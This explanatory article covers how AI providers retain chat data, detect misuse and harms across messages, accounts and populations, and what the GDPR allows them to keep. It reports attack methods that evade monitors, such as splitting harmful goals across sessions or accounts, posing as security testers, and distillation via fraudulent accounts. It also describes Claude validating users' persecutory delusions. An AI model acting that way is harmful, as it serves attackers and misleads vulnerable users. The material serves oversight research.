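# Chat privacy and the detection of harmful AI use

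## What AI companies keep from conversations, and why they look at it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot run on company servers, so the company receives whatever a person types and must decide how long to keep it and who may read it. Chat privacy concerns these decisions, which also determine what the company can notice. If it keeps and reads nothing, it will probably miss a user who spends a week coaxing a model towards working malware, and it will struggle to tell whether ordinary users are coming to rely on the model in ways that hurt them.

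The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the prompts. Consumers are people with a personal account. A customer is a business or other organisation that uses a model under a commercial contract, often through an API, an interface that lets its own software send prompts and receive answers. A bank's help chatbot may work this way, so someone who has never opened an account with OpenAI can still be sending it text. Consumers and customers get quite different terms, which are easy to confuse.

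Content means the text, images and files in prompts and outputs. Metadata means the records around them, such as times, account numbers and token counts (tokens are the word fragments in which a model processes text). Metadata can still reveal what the content is about. Providers run safety classifiers, which are automated models that score content or a model's internal activity for signs of a defined harm. OpenAI's developer documentation counts their output as metadata, even though a self-harm score, for example, reveals something fairly intimate about what a person wrote.

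### The life of a message

When someone types a question into an app that a business has built on a provider's model, the provider's servers run the model on the text and return an answer. The model itself keeps none of the text. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others on its Azure cloud, calls them stateless, meaning that no prompts are stored in them. The servers, however, cache the intermediate numbers from the model's computation, because recomputing a long prompt at every turn would be slow. OpenAI may keep this cache, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud has the same limit and caches by default unless the customer switches it off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

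Classifiers score the message while this goes on. Microsoft, for example, checks prompts and answers in real time and filters out content that crosses a set threshold. Neither step requires storing the text, so scoring can continue under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers as working on each interaction individually.

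Providers differ in how much they log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all API use, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google does the same for developers who use its Gemini API directly. Its *Abuse monitoring* lists the prompt, any added context and the output among the data it retains. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, however, Google runs a classifier first and may log prompts only when the classifier detects something suspicious.

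Copies of a conversation can also exist outside the abuse log, each with its own retention period. Some API features have to store a conversation in order to continue it later. OpenAI calls this stored data application state, and for certain features it lasts until the customer deletes it. The business that built the app may also keep its own log. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes developer-owned logs, which have a default maximum of 55 days. Google now turns these logs on by default in Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026.

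People read some of the logged conversations. If there are signs of abuse on Azure, Microsoft's system may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. Software, including language models, reviews the sample first, and Microsoft employees then review it if necessary. They fetch single records by request number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves the access. Reviewers also read consumer chats for reasons other than abuse. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Consumers who use Microsoft's Copilot cannot opt out of human review.

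Companies don't immediately erase the chats that users delete. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's view at once, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the company up to 30 days to remove it from its systems, or longer where security or the law requires. Anthropic has the same 30-day limit, but its *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep chats that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers. Anthropic can therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the text that would show whether it was right. Courts can also stop companies from deleting chats, as OpenAI had to tell its users during The New York Times's lawsuit.

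### How long each company keeps content

The table gives the main periods in force in December 2026. Law, security and policy enforcement can lengthen nearly all of them.

| Kind of use | Provider | How long content stays | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Current in December 2026 |
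| Consumer account | Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged | Training choice since August 2025 |
| Consumer account | Google (Gemini) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity-saving off; up to 3 years after human review | Updated 5 May 2026 |
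| Consumer account | Microsoft (Copilot) | New app: until the user deletes it, with no period stated; older app: 18 months by default | New app since 18 August 2026 |
| Ordinary API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store content until deletion | Current in December 2026 |
| Ordinary API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Current in December 2026 |
| Ordinary API | Google (Gemini API) | 55 days | Current in December 2026 |
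| Ordinary API | Google (Google Cloud, most Google models) | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Current in December 2026 |
| Ordinary API | Microsoft (Azure) | Samples selected for human review, with no period stated | Last revised 3 October 2025 |
| ZDR | OpenAI | None after processing, apart from a cache of up to 24 hours and images flagged as possible child abuse | Current in December 2026 |
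| ZDR | Anthropic | Set by individual agreement | Current in December 2026 |
| ZDR | Google (Google Cloud) | None, if the customer avoids or switches off every feature that stores data | Current in December 2026 |
| ZDR | Microsoft (Azure, "modified abuse monitoring") | None for abuse review; optional features may still store content | Last revised 3 October 2025 |

Anthropic's consumer terms date from August 2025, when the company began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by 28 September whether it could train models on their chats. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude's policy with new data training choices* summarized the choice as up to five years of storage for those who agreed and deletion within thirty days for those who did not. Under Anthropic's current wording, though, the thirty days start when the user deletes a conversation, and a chat that nobody deletes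 stays in the history. The five years apply to de-identified copies in training pipelines, and only for chats that the user began or resumed after turning on the training setting. Turning it off keeps chats out of future training but does not remove them from models that Anthropic has already trained or is training at the time.

For most customers, Google Cloud's 90-day retention rule is milder than the Gemini API's 55-day rule, despite the longer period. The 55-day rule covers everyone's prompts, while the 90-day rule covers only prompts that a classifier flagged as suspicious. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt from the 90-day rule by default.

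Microsoft's privacy page for Azure OpenAI used to give a data retention limit of "up to thirty (30) days." Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, pointed out that this limit had disappeared from the page. Vikram Singh, a Microsoft employee who moderates the forum, replied in February 2025 that it still applied, but a forum reply is a weak basis for a compliance policy. Microsoft's current page describes in detail who may access stored prompts but gives no deadline for deleting them.

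Zero data retention (ZDR) varies by provider and does not always mean that nothing is stored. OpenAI grants it only to approved customers, and still keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. On Google Cloud, customers must turn off certain features to get ZDR, and a few features are incompatible with it. Google stores queries for up to three days if the customer lets the model consult Google Search, or thirty if it uses Google Maps. Microsoft restricts its equivalent to customers that are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may still review their prompts automatically at the time of use. Anthropic makes an exception for its top models, requiring businesses that use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of storage, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention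 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The promises also differ over metadata. Under ZDR, OpenAI promises to keep customer content out of its abuse logs but makes no such promise about metadata. Once Google approves a Gemini API project, it clears both content and identifiable metadata, such as IP addresses, before logging anything, according to Google documentation quoted by a developer in the forum thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*. Customers comparing zero-retention offers may want to ask about metadata as well as content.

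### "Not used for training" does not mean "not stored"

A company that promises not to train its models on a conversation may still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still keeps logs for 30 days by default. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats are not used for training and do not appear in the user's history, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Microsoft does not train its foundation models on chats in the new Copilot app, but keeps them so that users can return to them. If a Gemini user turns off activity-saving, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but it stores them for 72 hours and its human reviewers may still help to police them.

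Opting out of training does not exclude every conversation. Anthropic will still use a conversation for model improvement if its systems flag the conversation for safety review or if the user reports it. This exception appears in both the company's privacy policy of 8 July 2026 and the previous version, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the two.

### Two reasons to look

The familiar reason for looking at conversations is to catch deliberate misuse. This calls for individual signals, findings that point to a particular request, conversation or account, because the provider wants to refuse, warn or suspend somebody. OpenAI argues that harmful intentions may become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, as when people repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or pass off a threat as routine research. Finding misuse by analysing several conversations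 or accounts together is called cross-session detection. It needs some memory of earlier interactions, which a ZDR contract takes away from the provider. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, since it was introducing a product to fill the gap, but the argument hardly depends on its word, because a system that sees one message at a time has very little evidence of misuse if someone splits a dangerous request into ten harmless-looking parts.

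The other reason is to reassess whether a deployed system still serves people well, since the world can change while the model stays the same. Suppose that in March most people who ask an assistant about a new medicine are also seeing a doctor, but by October many no longer are, perhaps because local clinics have started sending routine questions to chatbots. Each conversation might look fine by itself. To see the change in proportions, a provider would need an aggregate signal, which is a count, rate, trend or group description computed over many users and not meant to reveal any one of them.

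Providers' terms allow this kind of study, though they describe it more blandly. Google lists understanding how people use its services among its legal grounds, and gives producing usage metrics as an example. Anthropic's July 2026 policy added research on "the societal impacts of AI" to the stated uses of personal data, and now states that the company may publish aggregated findings. Microsoft has outside research organisations examine Copilot logs to learn how people search for extremist material and to compare trends across the industry.

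Deleting conversations after 30 days makes it hard to compare use over months. By October, API customers' conversations from March are mostly gone, so the provider has a March figure only if it computed one at the time. It cannot return to the deleted conversations to measure something new. If it improves its classifier in June, it cannot rescore them either, so a rise between March and October could come from the users or from the new classifier. Consumer histories last longer and can be reanalyzed, but people can delete chats. They probably delete the embarrassing or painful ones first, so an old month may look calmer in the archive than it was.

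One way to keep data past a retention limit is to remove identifiers and keep the rest. How much protection this gives depends on what remains. Anonymous data can no longer reasonably be tied to a person. Pseudonymised data has lost its direct identifiers, such as the name and account number, but someone could still link it back to a person. A chat without an account number that mentions a village, an employer and a rare illness is pseudonymised at best. Companies tend to write "de-identified" or "disconnected from your account", either of which could mean anonymous or pseudonymised. Aggregate data can also identify someone if the group is small enough. A report that one employee of a twelve-person firm asked about bankruptcy may be enough for the other eleven to work out who it was.

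Removing identifiers also has a drawback for the user, who may no longer be able to have the chat deleted. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule does not apply to chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google keeps contractor-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It says this is because the reviewed copies are no longer connected to the user's account.

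## Working out which records each kind of harm requires

How much a provider needs to keep depends on which harms it wants to detect. Some harms are clear from a single message, so the provider can deal with them before it stores anything. Others become visible only when it compares weeks of activity on one account or counts events across millions of users. It makes sense to keep only the smallest record that would reveal each harm.

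That record doesn't have to be text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen kinds of threat to software built on language models and proposes what to log for each. It proposes logging the raw prompt to catch users who tell the model to ignore its rules. For instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document the model retrieves, it also proposes logging metadata, such as the document's source and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Some attackers disguise a forbidden word by putting invisible characters between its letters, and a count of those characters may be enough to detect this. Software has to read the text to compute this simple score, but the provider can then delete the text.

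The table orders some harms by the size of the record that reveals them.

| Smallest record | Example of a harm | What software must examine | What the provider must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | A request for help making a virus spread better | Content | Nothing, if refusing is enough |
| One conversation | A chatbot feeding a user's delusion | Content of the whole conversation | A score |
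| One account over weeks | Buying restricted goods through intermediaries | Content | Content or a written summary |
| Several accounts | Copying a model's abilities through fake accounts | Mostly metadata | Metadata that links the accounts |
| A population over months | A rise in emotional reliance | Content of a large sample | Scores or monthly counts |

### One message or one conversation

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the proposal as gain-of-function research, which means genetically altering an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic could refuse the request based on its content alone, without keeping any records,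 but it needed records to work out who was behind it. It investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

Judging one message at a time works badly when the same request can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic also found two researchers using Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins. Its classifier mostly allowed this by design, because such work can lead to painkillers as well as paralysing agents. A longer record might not have shown which purpose the work served either, and Anthropic does not assert that these scientists intended harm.

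Delusions usually take a whole conversation to show. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of Claude conversations in which users believed that someone was persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude kept confirming the belief, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof, while the users' initial suspicion grew into an elaborate conspiracy theory. A classifier that scored each reply alone might miss this, since "you're absolutely right" is a good answer to someone who suspects that an email is a scam. But once a classifier has scored the whole conversation, the provider can keep the score and delete the text.

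The same goes for some misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some involving such attacks, to test whether and when automated monitors raise the alarm. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be a lucky guess, and one at message 71 would come too late to stop the passwords from reaching the attacker.

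The better monitors were good at telling attacks from harmless work. Given one random transcript of each kind, they would score the attack higher about 95% of the time. But all 17 set-ups did poorly at raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. A provider can therefore use a score computed at the end of a conversation to identify an attacker and ban the account, but not to protect the people whose passwords have already been stolen. To stop the attack, the monitor has to judge the content as it arrives.

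### One account over weeks

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, or someone claiming to be one, used Claude for routine purchasing tasks: finding intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafting emails asking for quotes and preparing tender documents. The orders included German magnetometers, supposedly for civilian biomedical work, and several thousand space-grade solar wafers. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane" and says this makes such procurement particularly hard to identify.

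The manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A classifier for sanctions evasion might have caught those briefings one at a time, but connecting them with the magnetometers required someone to see the content of the whole account. Metadata would have shown only a busy office worker, and a low score on each request would have given little indication of where the goods were going. In another case, a group in northern Yemen building guided rockets deliberately split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose.

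Signs that a user is at risk can also be spread over several chats. Someone might write about wanting to die in one chat, then ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines in another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described this as a problem the company was still researching. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. A model now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them when a later chat raises a related concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and does not use them for general personalisation.

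A safety summary keeps more detail than a score but less than the full chat. For example, it can record that a user mentioned a plan last Tuesday and leave out the rest of what the user wrote. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more once the provider has deleted the original chat, because the summary can no longer be checked against it.

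Summaries can also help investigators study past misuse. Anthropic wrote one for each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used them to work out which behaviour distinguished the most dangerous users.

Some delusions also develop over many conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from people who had been through such episodes and reports that some of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, in hundreds of conversations, within months. Scoring each conversation would still be useful, but only if the provider could tell which scores belonged to the same person.

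### Several accounts together

In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains why the individual requests looked harmless. The attackers' software divided each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Legitimate security testers routinely do these jobs, and the attackers told Claude they were testers. The software kept track of how the jobs fitted together, so an instance of Claude could do its part without access to the wider plan.

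Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It also cites evidence that would show up in request times and token counts, without a close reading of the text. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which is faster than people can type. Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, a sign that it was sorting through stolen files. But a company running an automated test on its own network would probably produce similar records, so telling an attack from a test would still require the content.

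A small calculation shows how much a provider gains by linking requests. Suppose that the odds of a given user being an attacker are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times likelier from an attacker than from an ordinary user, perhaps because it makes up 3% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. By Bayes's rule, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* requests:

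odds of an attacker = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ

One request leaves the probability at about 0.0015%, which nobody would act on. Twenty requests, each no more suspicious than the first, multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise the probability to about 3%. Thirty such requests multiply the odds by about 190,000 and raise the probability to about 66%.

The calculation assumes that all the requests come from the same user or group, that the starting odds and the factor of 1.5 are right, and that the requests are independent once we know whether the sender is an attacker. Independence is the weakest assumption. A tester who runs a scan will naturally ask for help reading the results, so the second request may add no evidence. If the thirty requests came in fifteen such pairs, the probability would be only about 0.4%. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would reduce the probability for thirty independent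 requests from 66% to about 20%. Requests that ordinary users are more likely to send than attackers should lower the odds, so a provider that counts only the suspicious ones will overestimate the risk. Even if the 66% is correct, about one in three users with that probability would not be attackers.

An attacker can also exploit the need for linking by spreading requests across accounts. If the thirty requests come from three accounts that the provider cannot connect, each account reaches only about 0.06%. To do the sum, the provider needs an identifier that links the requests and a running score, which it can update without keeping the text. But if the provider later learns of a method of attack, the score won't help it find earlier victims.

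In some cases, metadata provides most of the evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted the answers for distillation, which is training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is not alarming, but the pattern became clear when variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

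DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic used IP addresses and other request metadata to attribute the campaigns, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also needed the content of the prompts to see that they resembled each other and targeted the same narrow abilities. Attackers know that providers look for clusters of related accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

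Linking chats does not always reveal the harm. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought they were flirting with a human. The instructions for each persona resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible within any exchange, although the model's reasoning mentioned the harm in a few sampled chats. The studio advertised its service as fully human. To recognise the fraud, an investigator had to compare the chats with what the studio was telling its customers, which may not be in the provider's logs.

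### A whole population over months

To learn whether more people are becoming dependent on its chatbot, a provider needs only aggregate counts, which it can get by running a classifier over many conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
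|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Some people are in more than one group. OpenAI could estimate the share of messages by scoring each message without keeping a record of who sent it. To estimate the share of users, it had to know which messages came from the same account, at least for a week.

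OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable. Because these signs are so rare, a small change in the classifier can change the result a lot. The estimates give a rough idea of scale, but they would make a poor baseline for a trend unless OpenAI also kept the old classifier and ran it on new conversations.

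A weekly rate also cannot show what happens to individuals. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran 25 classifiers for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names on over 3 million conversations. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode, comparing a random sample of these users with heavy users picked from each day's top 1,000 by number of messages. They also collected 4,076 survey responses from the two groups.

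The researchers then followed about 6,000 of the heavy users over three months. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that the classifier flagged, and fitted a straight line to see whether it was rising or falling. For the study, they stored only category labels tied to internal user identifiers, and no person read the conversations. This shows that a provider can study change in individuals with stored labels alone, though a dated record of when somebody seemed lonely is still very personal.

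Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while for a small number the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs mostly held steady or declined, but they increased in a small group. An average over all users could easily have hidden that increase. The researchers could not determine from the labels why this group was changing, or separate the effect of the chatbot from events in the users' lives.

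In a randomised trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT by text or with one of two voice personalities, answering questionnaires along the way. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Those who used ChatGPT the most reported more emotional dependence and less socialising. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random but not the hours people spent on it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The questionnaires measured how each person was doing before and after, which chat logs do not.

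In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues analysed each transcript on its own because privacy restrictions prevented them from following anyone from one conversation to the next. They chose a definition of harm to suit this limit, calling a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own or acts against their own values. They could rarely confirm any of this from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for it. They drew 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and analysed them with Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations without showing them to people. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe.

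Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking regrettable actions in 0.018%. Users may not return to tell the AI that a message it wrote ruined a friendship, and the researchers regard both figures as probable underestimates.

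To measure the trend over time, the researchers had to use other data, because Anthropic deletes ordinary Claude.ai data after a limited period. They used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled over 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase.

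The rise is hard to interpret because people who rate conversations are not typical users and may change over time. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer people will click to complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common. The researchers say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause. Stored scores would not have helped them, because Claude Opus 4.5 did not exist in 2024 to produce any. A provider that starts now could store monthly counts and, whenever it replaces a classifier, run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations. It could then tell how much of a jump came from the new classifier without keeping old chats.

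Such a provider would also need enough conversations. Suppose that a harm rises from 0.15% to 0.20% of conversations. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a change of this size if it is real. The number of conversations required in each period is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

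Here *p*₁ is 0.0015, *p*₂ is 0.0020, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a two-sided test at those levels. The result is about 110,000 conversations per period, in which the provider would expect to find about 165 cases in the first period and 220 in the second. With fewer conversations, the same difference in rates could too easily be due to chance.

This assumes random samples of independent conversations and a classifier that makes no mistakes. Conversations are not independent if a few heavy users supply many of the cases, as they did in the ChatGPT study. The provider could sample one conversation per user, but it would then be measuring something closer to the share of users affected. Classifier mistakes are a bigger problem. If the classifier catches every real case but also flags 1% of harmless conversations, the number of conversations required rises to about 740,000 per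 period. And if that 1% drifts up to 1.05% while nothing changes among users, the provider will still see an increase about as large as the one it was looking for.

By this standard, Anthropic's sample from one week in December was more than large enough. Anthropic's sample of rated conversations averages roughly 35,000 a month, which is too few to detect such a small change from one month to the next but enough for the much more common moderate cases. A business whose chatbot has 5,000 conversations a month would need 22 months of conversations for each period it compares. It will have to look for bigger changes or use another method.

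Another way is to ask people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental-health harm linked to chatbots, 90 of them from relatives, partners and others who knew the person affected. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. Among the 64 accounts that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, far longer than the 30 days that many API logs are kept. People chose whether to send in a report, so the study does not measure how common such harm is.

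*Living with AI Companions* (2026) used surveys to follow 439 people and found that sustained use of AI for companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. By the follow-up, 108 of them had stopped using chatbots, but the researchers could still ask them how they were. A provider's logs would contain nothing about these people after they left, so the provider could not tell whether they had recovered, got worse or moved to a competitor.

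## What data-protection law lets a developer keep and analyse

A provider must check whether the law allows it to keep the records it needs. For users in the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and also binds foreign companies that offer services there. It governs any processing of personal data, including reading it, so it also covers software that scans a message and deletes it a second later.

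The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the controller is the provider. If a bank builds a help chatbot on the provider's model, the bank is normally the controller and the provider is its processor, which acts on the bank's instructions. If the provider studies the bank's chats for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that study and needs its own legal ground.

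Suppose a provider runs a classifier that scores every chat in its consumer app for suicidal intent, and stores each score with the date and account number. The provider wants to use the scores in three ways, which the law treats quite differently: to show a helpline number when a score is high, to notice users who are getting worse over several weeks, and to count high-scoring chats each month.

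### Whether the score is personal data

The GDPR covers only information about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology available. The stored score is clearly personal data, because the account number leads to a user. If the provider replaces the account number with a random code but keeps the table that links codes to accounts, the score is pseudonymised and is still personal data. A monthly count of 4,812 chats is not personal data.

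Lawyers long disagreed about whether pseudonymised data remains personal in the hands of someone without the table linking codes to names. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). It collected their comments, replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without telling the commenters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices privacy in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them.

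The Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is always personal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. Such data can fall outside the law for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But it may remain personal for the organisation that holds the key, and that organisation's duty to tell people about recipients depends on its own position when it collects the data, according to the legal journal eucrim. The Court was applying the EU institutions' own data-protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. It sent the case back to the lower court.

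In the example, a university that receives coded scores without the table might therefore hold no personal data. The provider would still hold personal data and would have to tell users about the sharing. Sending the university the chats would be riskier, since the text may still identify people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, calls this a "recipient-specific approach". The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

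A chat may also contain personal data about people who have never used the service. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), raised this in a letter to the European Commission about search logs. Anonymising the person who typed a search doesn't anonymise the people named in it, whom the GDPR still protects. If a user writes that their brother has been hoarding pills, removing the user's account number leaves the information about the brother in the text. Keeping only the score removes most of this problem.

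The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The member states' joint position of 21 October 2026 instead keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled over 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing definition applies until the two sides agree.

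Critics dislike the member states' position for opposite reasons. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that it weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that it retreats from simplification. The provider in the example holds the account table, so its scores would be personal data under either definition. The university would benefit more from the Commission's wording, because it could be surer that the coded scores were outside the law.

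### A stated purpose and no more data than it needs

Article 5's principle of purpose limitation applies to all personal data. The provider must specify its purpose when it collects the data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. "Improving safety" is probably too vague, but "offering crisis support to users who express suicidal intent" is specific enough to check the rest of the design against. That purpose would plainly not cover using the scores to choose advertisements.

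Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is needed for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a provider can also collect too little. For example, a classifier that processes one sentence at a time can mistake song lyrics for a statement of intent. Minimisation therefore does not forbid analysing the whole conversation if a shorter extract would give less accurate results. Storage limitation then requires the provider to delete or anonymise the data once it is no longer needed for the purpose. The GDPR does not set a number of days, and the periods in the table are one reasonable design.

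| Purpose | What the provider needs | When it can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | The score of the current chat | When the chat ends |
| Noticing that a user is getting worse | Dated scores linked to the account | After some weeks, unless the risk continues |
| Counting chats each month | One total | The scores go after counting, and the total can stay |

The three purposes don't justify one shared database of scores. The monthly count is the least personal of the three, so the chance that it might need checking is a weak reason to keep every score, the provider's most personal record, for a year. A provider might be able to defend keeping the score behind a ban for years to stop the same fraudster from coming back, but it would struggle to explain why it still needed a suicide score from one bad night.

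Article 5 also requires data to be accurate, which is difficult when the harm is rare. OpenAI estimated that 150 in every 100,000 weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable for a helpline message, which might briefly puzzle the other users, but it is a poor basis for a lasting note on someone's account.

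### Legitimate interests and the three-step test

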